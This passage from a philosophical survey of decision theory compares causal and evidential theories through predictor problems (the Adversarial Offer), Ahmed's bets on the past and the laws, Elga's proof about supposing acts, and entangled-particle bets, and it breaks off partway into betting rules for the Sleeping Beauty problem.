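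### Paying to avoid the offer

A loss "in expectation" may not persuade a causal theorist, since the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. If the seller's predictions were perfect, the buyer would lose her dollar every time. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the loss is certain even though the seller is imperfect. He makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay him $0.20 not to offer them. He has not tried to predict whether she will pay, and she cannot commit herself on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

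A causal theorist knows on Monday that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she gets the chance. She is not choosing a box yet, so she treats her purchase like any other event she can foresee and takes account of its correlation with the prediction. She expects to lose $0.25 on Tuesday, so she pays the $0.20. She has lost $0.20 for certain, whereas refusing both offers would have cost her nothing.

This is a "diachronic" Dutch book, because the offers come on different days and an agent who follows causal theory on both is guaranteed a loss. Someone might object that the bookie in a proper Dutch book must not know more than the agent. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to the seller, who never looks inside.

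The reasoning on Monday does not seem to be at fault, because an evidentialist who knew she would follow causal theory on Tuesday would also pay. Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* uses a similar case. An agent can take $35 in one room, or enter another room and take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor has put the whole $100 in whichever box he predicted she would leave, or $50 in each if he predicted she would take the envelope. The causal values of the boxes add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and a causal theorist never takes the $40 envelope. She foresees that she will probably pick an empty box, so she takes the $35.

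Spencer argues that a rational agent would never do this. If one decision includes an option certain to pay $40, and every option in another pays $35, she should prefer to face the first, since she can take the $40. By the same principle, the buyer should prefer Tuesday's offer, which she can decline, to a sure loss of 20 cents.

### Two sets of odds

Abram Demski has a more general argument. Suppose Death's predictions are perfect, travel is free, and the man in Damascus has settled on even credences about where he will go. As he chooses a city, a bookie offers him a side bet that costs 1 unit of utility and pays 3 if he survives. The causal weight on survival is one half, so the bet is worth 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and he accepts. After he has committed himself, but before he learns anything else, the bookie offers him 0.5 units to promise to pay 3 if he survives. He is now certain that he will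 die, so he accepts this too. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and he is 0.5 units worse off whether he lives or dies.

He cannot avoid the loss by foreseeing the second bet. The bookie will offer it whether or not he takes the first, so when he chooses a city the first bet still looks worth an extra 0.5.

The bookie can also reverse the order, selling a bet before the agent acts and buying it back while she acts. In the Adversarial Offer, suppose the buyer is certain that she will buy a box and that the seller expects this, and thinks she is equally likely to buy either one. For 20 cents, a bookie sells her a side bet that is void unless she buys box 1. If she does, it pays her $1.50 if the box is empty and costs her $1.50 if it is full. Beforehand, the bet is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × 1.50 − 0.25 × 1.50), or about 38 cents, to her. While she is choosing, he offers her 10 cents to take the other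 side of the same bet. By her causal weights, box 1 is as likely to be full as empty, so the other side has an expected value of zero and she accepts the 10 cents. The side bets cancel out, and she is 10 cents poorer whichever box she buys.

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, finds the same fault in causal theory. When causal theorists choose an act, they disregard what it indicates, but they take that evidence into account in later decisions. Ahmed concludes that causal theory is wrong.

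A causal theorist could answer that her weights are a device for comparing acts, and that she never believes the man in Damascus has an even chance of living. But if she evaluates the side bet together with the act, those weights still determine what she will pay for it. A better answer is that the argument applies only to acts the agent thinks she might perform. Someone certain she will take both of Newcomb's boxes assigns that act the same causal and evidential value, and bets conditional on her taking one box are worth nothing to her. So the argument does not refute two-boxing by an agent who knows she will two-box. It is most effective in unstable cases, where the agent cannot be sure what she will do.

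### Waiting for credences to settle

Armendt's reply to Egan about Mary and her rival relied on Mary's credences changing as she deliberated, and the buyer's credences will change too. As she leans towards box 1, she becomes more confident that it is empty and starts to favour box 2. If she is certain that the seller predicted a purchase, she will settle at the point where she thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box.

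But each box is then worth 1.50 − 1 = $0.50 to the buyer, so she still prefers buying to declining, whereas Mary could end up thinking that shooting was no better than refraining. The buyer finds the two boxes equally attractive and has to pick one. If she always settles ties alphabetically, and the seller knows it, he will profit.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a related complaint about Joyce's version of deliberation. If survival is worth $1,000,000 to the man in Damascus and staying saves him $1,000, he settles on a credence of 50.05 per cent that he will stay, which makes each city worth $500,500 to him. Suppose he is then offered, for $1, a coin whose result Death could not have predicted. He values using it at 500,000 + 500 − 1 = $500,499, so he turns it down, although it would give him an even chance of escaping a predictor who otherwise always finds him. Similarly, the buyer would not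 pay a cent for a coin that would turn her average loss of 25 cents into an average gain of 50.

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, concludes instead from the instability that the agent should remain undecided. An act should maximise expected utility at the moment of choice, but once she has decided to buy a given box or to decline, that option does not. If the seller cannot foresee how her indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average, does better than an evidentialist, and has no reason to pay the $0.20 on Monday.

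If the seller can foresee the buyer's choice, Schwarz concedes that the problem has no stable solution. He finds declining intuitively better than buying, and sees no appeal in the idea that she ought to buy a box. He could also understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of the options. In that case, an agent who expects that she will foolishly buy a box may reasonably pay to prevent it. This seems to describe Monday's choice fairly, but it doesn't tell a predictable buyer what to do on Tuesday. Schwarz's preference for declining also needs a basis other than causal expected utility, which always ranks buying at least one of the boxes above declining.

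### Ratifiability and randomising

A requirement of ratifiability does not help either. Given a decision to do each of the three things, the options are worth:

| Decision | Box 1 | Box 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$0.25 | at least $1.25 | $0 |
| Buy box 2 | at least $1.25 | −$0.25 | $0 |
| Buy neither | at least $1.25 | at least $1.25 | $0 |

In every row, some other option is better than the one she has decided on, so none of the three is ratifiable.

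If she can toss a coin that the seller cannot predict, she can use it to choose the box. The box she gets will then be full at least half the time, for an average gain of at least 50 cents, and this choice is ratifiable. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that, without the ratifiability requirement, causal theory never makes tossing the coin strictly better than simply picking a box, so a causal theorist may not toss it. They also answer that if box 1 always contained an extra cent, she might not be indifferent between the boxes.

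The seller can also counter the coin toss by leaving both boxes empty whenever he predicts it. Tossing the coin is then no longer ratifiable, since a buyer who has decided to toss it should expect empty boxes and would rather keep her dollar. However, a buyer who thinks the seller has predicted a toss also expects empty boxes, so she may decline to buy and avoid the loss.

To get round this, Oesterheld and Conitzer let the seller watch her choose. If he sees her toss a coin, he empties both boxes before she opens one. Tossing the coin would now cause her to lose her dollar, so, as a causal theorist, she will not do it, and she is back in the original problem. They see no reason to think this less realistic than predicting her choice. Armendt thinks that problems that forbid or penalise randomising impose a restrictive constraint from outside. This one does, but the constraint applies equally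 to the evidentialist, who still loses nothing.

Randomising in one's head may not be enough. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, explains why with a bet on two brothers, Tom and Tim, from an animal shelter. The staff have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to send two cats or two dogs. If Tom is a cat, the agent must bet $100 that Tim is a dog, and if Tom is a dog, she must bet that Tim is a cat. Each bet is fair by itself, since Tim is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but the combination always loses because the brothers are the same species.

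Plommer argues that some attempts to solve unstable cases with "mixed decisions", in which the agent chooses a probability for each act, make the same error by valuing the mixture at the average of the acts' values. If the buyer decides to pick a box "at random" but the seller can still predict her pick three times in four, the mixture is worth −$0.25, not the $0.50 that each box seemed to be worth separately.

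The same issue arises when the predictor simulates the buyer. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) describes a variant in which the seller runs a copy of the buyer and puts the $3 in the box the copy doesn't choose. If the buyer and the copy can each choose by tossing their own coin, they choose different boxes half the time, and the buyer gains 50 cents on average. If their coins always landed the same way, she would lose her dollar on every purchase.

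### Caution

Other modifications of causal theory work by making the buyer more cautious. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that she might have imprecise credences, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. Suppose she judges each option by its lowest expected utility, as Sahlin and Weirich recommended for the bets on rain. If her lowest credence that a given box is full is 0.25, buying either box has a lowest expected value of −$0.25, so she declines. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This gives the right answer, but only because her credences are imprecise, and a causal theorist with precise credences about the seller would still buy.

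Solomon argues that a risk-averse causal theorist can take the envelope in Spencer's example. The same idea works less well here. With the risk function r(p) = p², buying a box that is full with probability p has a risk-weighted value of −1 + 3p². At p = 0.5 the value is −$0.25, so she declines. But as she becomes confident that she will decline, her credence that each box is full rises towards 0.75 or more. At 0.75, the value of buying a box is about $0.69, so she again wants to buy.

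### Is losing over time irrational?

A causal theorist might accept the verdicts on both days and deny that the sequence shows anything wrong with them. She already accepts that it can be worth becoming a one-boxer before the prediction but not afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in Newcomb's problem she loses her influence over the boxes once the prediction is made, but nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday. The seller made his prediction on Sunday, and the buyer learns nothing new about it overnight.

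Spencer, although a critic of causal theory, does not think that being open to loss over time refutes it. He adapts an example of Ahmed's in which the agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent one containing $10. The opaque box contains $50 if a reliable predictor forecast that she would take it alone, and a $50 debt if he forecast that she would take both. Before looking inside, she must either stake $75 to win $25 on his having been right, or stake $25 to win $75 on his having been wrong. Her totals are:

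| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| One box, bet he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Both boxes, bet he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

If her credences about the box are even, a causal theorist takes both boxes and then bets that the predictor was right. She is certain to lose $15, though another pair of choices would have guaranteed her a $25 gain. Spencer considers neither choice irrational. He compares her earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is best by her own credences, whatever the other does.

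The same defence fails for his own example, as he points out, and for the 20-cent fee. If the buyer thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box, her Monday and Tuesday selves both assign a causal expected utility of $0.50 to the plan to buy a box and −$0.20 to the plan to opt out. They agree that buying is the better plan, so a conflict between them cannot explain why she pays.

The argument for two-boxing may commit causal theorists to a stricter standard. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* traces the argument to the principle that nobody should choose an act if she knows that some identifiable alternative would leave her better off. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a matching principle for sequences of acts, which paying the fee violates. But a causal theorist has reason not to judge a single act by whether it belongs to the best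 plan. Schwarz points out, in discussing a similar problem, that some plans have the highest causal expected utility only if the agent believes she won't follow them. For instance, the plan to buy box 1 looks good only to someone who expects the seller to have predicted something else.

Schwarz finds another case, from Gallow's *Escaping the Cycle*, more puzzling. An agent chooses one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box he predicts she will end up with, $100 in the one after it and a $100 debt in the remaining one. Suppose she has taken A. If he predicted that she would keep it, A contains $0 and B contains $100. If he predicted a swap, A contains the debt and B contains $0. Either way, swapping leaves her $40 better off than keeping A, so a causal theorist always swaps and, if the predictor is perfect,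 always loses $60. An evidentialist keeps her box and breaks even. Schwarz defends the causal theorist by comparing the case to Newcomb's problem, since the predictor puts the debt in her box because he foresees that she will swap. This defence is not available for the Adversarial Offer, where the seller puts at least as much money in the boxes as they cost together, and the buyer loses by choosing the wrong one.

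Evidential theory may be open to some objections of this kind. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), under the assumptions behind recent charges of inconsistency over time, any other theory that satisfies two attractive postulates faces the same charge.

### How good the seller has to be

A causal theorist could instead doubt that anyone can predict her well enough. But the seller needs to do only slightly better than chance. If he is right with probability ½ + ε, the box she buys is full with probability ½ − ε, and he can make a profit by replacing the $3 with an amount m such that

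2 < m < 2/(1 − 2ε)

If the prize is more than $2, the buyer will think at least one of the boxes is worth buying. If it is also below the upper limit, the seller pays out less than $1 on average. A seller whose predictions are 51 per cent accurate could set the prize at $2.02. At least one box would then have a causal value of a cent or more, but its evidential value would be 0.49 × 2.02 − 1, or about minus one cent.

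People are often this predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponents' moves. By October 2020, it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller who had its source code could predict its choices perfectly.

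In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) agrees that moderately accurate prediction is feasible and describes ways to set up Newcomb's problem using ordinary statistical patterns in people's choices. He defends two-boxing in those cases, but argues that no realistic method could produce "Newcomb insurance", the problem behind Spencer's example with the $10 and the side bets. If a predictor managed it by simulating the agent's thoughts, causal theory could become unstable, though Neal thinks reasonable ways of resolving the instability lead to a sensible decision.

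The important question in the Adversarial Offer is whether the buyer's choice is still evidence about the prediction once she has accounted for everything she knows about herself. She can remove that evidence by choosing with a private coin, provided the seller does not punish her for using it. A buyer who has no coin and faces a seller who knows her habits better than she does can avoid the expected loss only by declining.

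## Bets on the past, the laws of nature and entangled particles

A buyer with a private coin could beat the seller in the Adversarial Offer. A coin does not help with the bets Arif Ahmed has described, which involve no predictor. In these bets, the agent stakes money on what the past and the laws of nature determine she will do.

McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, gives a simple example. A bet wins $1 if the past state of the world and the laws of nature together determine that the agent will accept it, and loses $1 otherwise. She is certain of determinism, the view that the past and the laws settle everything that happens later. If she accepts, then the past and the laws determined that she would, so she wins. Accepting is therefore like taking free money. But she has no influence over the past or the laws, so a causal theorist uses her plain credence p that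 they determine her to accept:

V(accept) = p · 1 − (1 − p) · 1 = 2p − 1

If she starts out only 30 per cent confident that she will accept, the bet is worth −$0.40 to her, so she turns down a guaranteed dollar.

### Betting on the Past

In that example, a causal theorist accepts if she is confident enough that she will. Ahmed's own case, Betting on the Past, is a more difficult case for causal theorists, because their formula gives the losing bet the higher value whatever the agent's credences. In the version in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Suzie must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

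| | P | Not P |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better in both columns. If p is her credence in P, the causal expected utilities are

V(Bet 1) = 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

V(Bet 2) = p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10

so a causal theorist takes Bet 1. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, the past did not cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. The evidential expected utilities are therefore −$1 and +$1. Deliberation doesn't help her either. Once she is sure that she will take Bet 1, p is 0, so she values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at −$10, and she takes Bet 1 in the full expectation of losing a dollar.

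Stated more carefully, without the word "cause", P says that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, and the actual laws of nature together determine that Suzie will take Bet 2. Suppose P is true and she takes Bet 2. For her to have taken Bet 1, either the distant past or the laws would have had to be different. On David Lewis's standard account of counterfactuals, the nearest world where she takes Bet 1 has the same history as ours until just before her choice, when a "small miracle" happens, such as a neuron firing in violation of the actual laws. The state of the world in 10 million BC is the same there, and P refers to the actual laws rather than the laws of that world, so P is still true and she would have won $10.

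She can therefore win the $10 only in a world that breaks the actual laws. The table can be relabelled accordingly:

| | The laws hold | The laws fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$1 | +$10 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 now looks like a bet at 10 to 1 that the laws of nature are about to fail, and Suzie is certain they won't.

A causal theorist might answer that this is only Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, where she already accepts that two-boxers end up with less. *Causal Decision Theory is false* gives two responses. The first is an informal poll, in seminars and pubs, in which everyone who heard the example preferred Bet 2, and the causal theorists among them denied that their theory recommends Bet 1. The second is that hardly any sensible person believes in a perfect predictor, but many sensible people believe that determinism is true and that they make free choices. This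 response is more serious, because a causal theorist can't dismiss the case as one that only a very odd agent would take herself to be in.

Giving up determinism doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the laws are probabilistic and Q is a proposition about the distant past. Suzie's credence in Q is 0.2 conditional on the first act and 0.8 conditional on the second. The first act wins $3 if Q is true and loses $1 if it is false, while the second wins $1 if Q is true and loses $3 if it is false. The first is $2 better whether or not Q is true, but its evidential value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −$0.20, while the second's is 0.8 − 0.6 = +$0.20.

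### Betting on the Laws

In Ahmed's other case, evidential and causal theorists ought to agree. An agent can endorse or deny D, the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold. She gets $1 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. Her credence in D is 0.9, and her choice neither influences D nor provides evidence about it. Plainly she should endorse D, since her expected gain is 90 cents if she endorses it and 10 cents if she denies it.

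The standard theory of counterfactuals gives a different answer when we put it into Stalnaker's formula. If D is true and she endorses it, the nearest world where she denies it contains a small miracle. D is false in that world, so she would have won by denying it too. Suppose she thinks that she is equally likely to endorse or deny D, and that if D is false, it would still have been false if she had chosen differently. Then:

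| What actually happens | Credence | Would endorsing win? | Would denying win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| D is true and she endorses it | 0.45 | Yes | Yes |
| D is true and she denies it | 0.45 | No | No |
| D is false and she endorses it | 0.05 | No | Yes |
| D is false and she denies it | 0.05 | No | Yes |

Endorsing D is worth 45 cents and denying it is worth 55 cents. If she were more confident that she would endorse D, both figures would rise by the same amount, so denying D is always worth 10 cents more.

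This is an exception to the argument that the versions agree about ordinary bets. That argument relied on the assumption that imaging on an act leaves the agent's credence in a causally independent state unchanged, which is false on the miracles account of nearness when the state is a deterministic law. Williamson and Sandgren (2021), in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, point out that Lewis's formula gives the right answer if we take D and its negation as the dependency hypotheses. It gives the wrong answer only if we spell out the hypotheses with Lewis's own counterfactuals.

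### Why one way of supposing an act is not enough

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no account of supposing can give causal theorists everything they want. His proof covers any theory that values an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then averaging the utilities, weighted by the resulting probabilities. Jeffrey's, Stalnaker's and Lewis's formulas all work this way.

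An agent faces two problems, with the same credences in both, and in each she can raise her hand or keep it down. In the first, raising her hand endorses D and keeping it down denies D. The second is a Newcomb problem without a predictor. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, combined with the laws in D, entails that she raises her hand. She gets a large amount M if H is true, and she also gets a small amount T if she keeps her hand down. Keeping it down is like taking both boxes, since it gets her T more whether or not H is true.

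Supposing each act gives some weight to each combination of D and H:

| | D and H | H only | D only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Keep it down | 0 | d | e | f |

Each row adds up to 1. The two zeros are there because if D is true, H settles what she does. In the second problem, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. A causal theorist wants the second figure to be higher however small T is compared with M, which requires

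d ≥ a + b

In the first problem, raising her hand is worth a to the agent and keeping it down is worth d + f. If d is at least a + b, then d + f is at least a. So keeping her hand down is at least as good in the first problem too, and she has no reason to endorse D, however confident she is of it.

Elga also shows where the trouble comes from. The agent thinks that she can influence neither D nor H, so it is natural to require that supposing an act leave her credence in each unchanged. Then a = P(D) = e and a + b = P(H) = d. The bottom row adds up to 1, so

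(a + b) + a + f = 1

and a cannot be more than one half. An agent whose credence in D is above one half therefore cannot hold both the laws and the past fixed while she compares her acts.

A causal theorist has to give up one of three things: endorsing D, taking the extra T, or using the same method of supposing for both problems. Evidentialists happily give up taking the extra T. Elga, a causal theorist, finds all three so appealing that he wishes he did not have to give one up.

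### Letting the past vary, or holding everything fixed

One response relies on Cian Dorr's view that if someone had acted differently in a deterministic world, the laws would have been the same but microscopic details of the distant past would have been different. An agent who uses these counterfactuals endorses D, but she raises her hand in the second problem because H would be true if she raised it. A defender can say that this hardly matters, since few people care about the exact state of the world in 1900.

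Williamson and Sandgren object that the original difficulty returns in bets on the past. Suppose a scientist is almost certain that the universe was once in a particular state, and must endorse or deny this claim in a paper. If a different choice would have required a different past, she may think the claim would be false if she denied it. The theory then permits her to deny something she is almost certain is true. Such a bet is unusual, but so is a bet on the laws, and it is hard to see why only one of them should matter.

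They prefer to hold both the laws and the past fixed, and they offer two ways to do it. One is to allow impossible worlds. In the nearest world where the agent denies D, the laws and the past are the same as in ours, even though together they entail that she endorses D. Given such worlds, "if I endorsed D, I would win" is true exactly when D is true. The two entries that are zero in Elga's table no longer have to be zero, so his proof does not apply.

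The drawback is that the agent has to evaluate contradictory outcomes. Williamson and Sandgren report that Schwarz made a similar suggestion in a 2014 blog post but worried about how to assign values to such outcomes. The two partly answer this worry by ranking worlds by how much impossibility they contain. A world where Thomas Hobbes secretly squared the circle is much more like ours than a world where every proposition is true. So the agent should consider worlds whose only contradiction is a local one at the moment of choice.

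The second way avoids impossible worlds by changing what the bet is about. People who bet on the laws care which laws hold in the actual world, and a small miracle in some other world doesn't change that. If D describes the actual world, it remains true of the actual world whatever the agent would have done. Someone could insist that the bet is about the laws of whichever world the agent would end up in. Williamson and Sandgren deny that this would be a genuine decision, because which dependency hypothesis is true would then depend on her choice.

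Gallow, who defended counterfactual decision theory against Hedden, has also proposed a theory of counterfactuals without miracles. It allows that if the agent had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. No possible world combines the different choice with both of these, so his theory, unlike Lewis's and Dorr's, can't evaluate them both by looking at a single nearest possible world.

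Holding everything fixed gives the right answer about the laws, but not in Suzie's case, because P is still outside her influence and Bet 1 still dominates. Williamson and Sandgren add a stranger case, in which a bet costs the agent $10 if she actually takes it and pays $100 if she actually doesn't. Declining it gets her nothing. If she is only 20 per cent confident that she will take it, its causal expected utility is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10 = $78, although nobody could win it.

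### Leaving out what the laws forbid

To deal with these cases, Sandgren and Williamson (2020) change the weights in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*. In their example, Simone is 99 per cent confident of some proposition about the past. A bet on it wins her a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses her $10 if it is false. She also knows that if it is true, the laws of nature determine that she will not bet. If her credences are the weights, the bet is worth $9,899.90. Yet she can win the car only by breaking those laws, so she should decline.

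Under their theory, which they call Selective Causal Decision Theory, Simone ignores outcomes that she knows would violate the laws. The weight on a dependency hypothesis K is

w(K, A) = P(K | the true hypothesis does not rule out A)

Simone's proposition rules out betting, so she evaluates the bet assuming the proposition is false. The bet is then worth −$10, and declining is worth $0. Likewise, P rules out Bet 1 and P's negation rules out Bet 2, so Suzie values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at +$1. In the usual Newcomb problem, no law prevents an agent from taking both boxes when the predictor expected her to take one, so she uses the ordinary causal weights and takes both.

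These are also the evidential values of Suzie's bets, so one might suspect that the theory is just a version of evidential theory. Sandgren and Williamson reply that it excludes an outcome because the agent cannot lawfully bring it about, not because the act is bad news. The distinction is clear enough when Suzie is certain what the laws forbid. But suppose she is slightly unsure, with a credence in P of 0.99 conditional on Bet 2 and 0.01 conditional on Bet 1. Bet 1 then has an evidential value of −$0.89 and Bet 2 of +$0.89. If the theory excludes only outcomes that she is certain violate the laws, she should go back to Bet 1. If it also excludes outcomes that probably violate them, it needs a threshold, and any threshold looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave the choice open. The strict reading seems closer to causal theory, but it lets a very slight doubt about the laws reverse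 the recommendation.

Boris Kment's proposal has a similar effect. As Elga summarises it, the agent evaluates each act on the assumption that performing it is compatible with every truth outside her causal influence. This assumption implies that P is false for Bet 1 and true for Bet 2, so Suzie takes Bet 2. Kment gives up the rule that a dominant act is always better when the states are causally independent of it. In this rough form, the proposal seems to go further than a causal theorist would like. Someone certain of determinism thinks that the only act compatible with the past and the laws is the one she will perform. If she assumed that taking one box was compatible with them, she would be assuming that she takes one box, and so would use evidential weights even in the ordinary Newcomb problem. A full version of the proposal would need a way for an agent who believes in determinism to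 avoid this.

Joyce prefers to keep the causal formula unchanged and deny that Suzie has a decision to make. If each state entails a particular act, he argues, then someone choosing between the acts is only trying to find out which state she is in. He doesn't think determinism rules out all choices. An agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella can use "rain" and "no rain" as her states, and neither entails a particular act. Suzie can't use states like these, because her payoffs depend on what the past determines.

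Sandgren and Williamson test this reply with three acts and three states, each of which rules out one act:

| | State 1 (rules out A) | State 2 (rules out B) | State 3 (rules out C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Every state leaves two acts open, so even on Joyce's view the agent appears to have a choice. If she is confident of state 1, the causal formula favours A because of a prize that nobody who performs A can win. If she ignores the forbidden outcomes, A is worth 0, while B and C are worth 10 each. The example counts strongly against treating all such cases as non-decisions, since the agent clearly needs advice and good advice is available.

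### Changing the credences or the context

Fusco tries to keep both of the causal theorist's verdicts by questioning whether the agent has the same credences when she acts in Elga's two problems. Because the prizes differ, she has reason to expect to act differently in each problem, and what she expects to do is evidence about H.

In her example, an agent in Hoboken, New Jersey, can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he expected her to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he expected her to go. If she starts out 75 per cent confident that she will stay, and trusts the predictor completely, staying is worth $7.50 and going is worth $3.75. She therefore leans towards staying and becomes more confident that the money is in Hoboken. In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in her bank account if he expected her to stay, and there is $5 in Secaucus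 whatever he expected. Going is $5 better whatever her credences, so she leans towards going. The agent starts both problems with the same credences but has different ones by the time she acts.

This shows that a causal theorist's credences can diverge in the way Fusco describes, but it does not seem to answer Elga's argument. Fusco holds that keeping one's hand down is better in the second problem whatever the agent's credences about her own act. Elga's inequality applies to any credences. If d is at least a + b for all of them, raising one's hand is never strictly better in the first problem, even after deliberation has made the agent confident that she will raise it. The New Jersey example avoids this because an agent whom the predictor expected to stay could still go to Secaucus. The corresponding possibility in Elga's table, where D and H are true and the agent keeps her hand down, has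 zero weight.

McNamara instead gives up the assumption that the agent should suppose acts in the same way in every problem. Whether a counterfactual sounds true can depend on which facts people hold fixed in a given context, as with Gallow's two-boxer. McNamara develops a version of Stalnaker's formula that allows for this and is meant to give the intuitive answers in both of Ahmed's cases.

Elga had suggested exploring this approach, in which an agent could hold the laws fixed when she bets on D and the past fixed when her payoff depends on H. The hard part, as he says, is specifying which method to use in general. Suppose that one movement of her hand settles both bets, and that she is almost certain of D. If she holds the laws fixed, she should raise her hand to get M, but if she holds the past fixed, she should keep it down to get T. A contextual theory needs a reason to prefer one method,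 and that reason can't depend on already knowing which answer we want. Even so, it gives up less than most other replies, since it keeps possible worlds, the causal formula and the view that these are real decisions.

### Entangled particles

Ahmed and Adam Caulton have looked for a conflict of this sort in an experiment that physicists can carry out. Certain pairs of particles are entangled, so measurements on them are correlated even when they are far apart. In a bet that illustrates the idea, the agent measures the spin of each particle along one of three directions, 120 degrees apart. If she measures both along the same direction, the results are always opposite, but if she uses two different directions, quantum mechanics gives opposite results a probability of only 1/4.

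She must choose two different directions, one for each particle, and may bet that the results will be opposite. She wins $5 if they are and loses $2 if they are not. The bet's evidential value is 0.25 × 5 − 0.75 × 2 = −$0.25 for every pair of directions, so an evidentialist declines.

Now suppose she believes that each particle left its source with a settled result, up or down, for each direction, and that her choice of directions doesn't affect these results. The two particles must have opposite results for each direction, since otherwise they would sometimes agree when she measured them the same way. With three directions and only two possible results, the first particle has the same result for at least two directions. If she picks those two, the measurements will come out opposite and she will win. At least one of the three pairs therefore wins whatever the settled results are, so her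 plain credences in winning with each pair must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. For that pair, the causal value of betting is at least 5/3 − 4/3, or about 33 cents, so a causal theorist bets. If she keeps betting this way, she can expect to lose 25 cents per bet.

Her beliefs fit the observed frequencies only if the particles' settled results are correlated with her choice of directions, even though neither influences the other. John Bell's theorem rules out the more natural combination, in which the results are settled in advance and have no connection with her choice. Critics can therefore say that the conflict depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. If measuring one particle instantly influences the other, the causal weights can reflect that influence and match the observed frequencies. Ahmed and Caulton concede that the conflict does not arise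 under the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result occurs in some branch of reality.

Another response is that the agent's choice influences the state in which the particles left their source. *Causal Decision Theory is false* discusses a theory of causation that implies this, on which a cause is something an agent could use to control its effect. On the same theory, Suzie's choice would influence whether P was true, so causal decision theory would recommend Bet 2. But every human act in a deterministic world would then influence the distant past, which is much harder to accept than backward causation in a few quantum experiments.

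## Bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem

Evidential and causal theorists can usually agree on their credence in the proposition they are betting on, and disagree only about how to use it. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, philosophers also disagree about the credence, even though the bet is on a fair coin.

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her briefly on Monday however it lands. If it landed heads, they then let her sleep until Wednesday. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that makes her forget the Monday awakening, then wake her briefly again on Tuesday. Every awakening seems the same to her, and she knows all this in advance. When she wakes up, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

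### One half or one third

Adam Elga, who introduced the problem to philosophers in 2000, argued that Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/3. She cannot tell a Monday after tails from a Tuesday after tails, so she should give them equal credence. Now suppose she learns that it is Monday. The researchers could just as well wait until Monday night to toss the coin, so she should then think that heads and tails are equally likely. "Heads and Monday" and "tails and Monday" must therefore have had equal credence before she learned the day, so all three possibilities have credence 1/3. Philosophers who accept this answer, called thirders, often add that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

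David Lewis argued that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes up. It was 1/2 on Sunday, when she was already certain that she would wake up, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking up. Halfers, who agree with him, assign 1/2 to heads and usually 1/4 to each of the two tails awakenings.

Lewis also concluded that Beauty's credence in heads should rise to 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday, which many halfers reject. He reasoned that she can then rule out "tails and Tuesday", which leaves her earlier credences of 1/2 in heads and 1/4 in "tails and Monday", a ratio of two to one. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that this exposes her to a Dutch book. For example, on Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. On Monday, after learning the day, she accepts a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Each bet is fair by her credence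 at the time, but together they lose her $5 however the coin lands. "Double halfers" avoid this by keeping a credence of 1/2 in heads after learning that it is Monday.

### Four rules for the same bet

Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, someone offers her a bet that wins g if the coin landed heads and loses l if it landed tails. Let h be her credence in heads.

A causal theorist treats whatever she does at any other awakening as fixed. If she loses a bet on the other day, she loses it whether or not she accepts this one, so it drops out of the comparison:

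V(accept) − V(decline) = h · g − (1 − h) · l

An evidential theorist notices that her situation is exactly the same at both awakenings. If she is certain that she will choose the same way each time, accepting means losing twice if the coin landed tails:

V(accept) − V(decline) = h · g − (1 − h) · 2l

Putting in the two credences gives four rules for when to accept:

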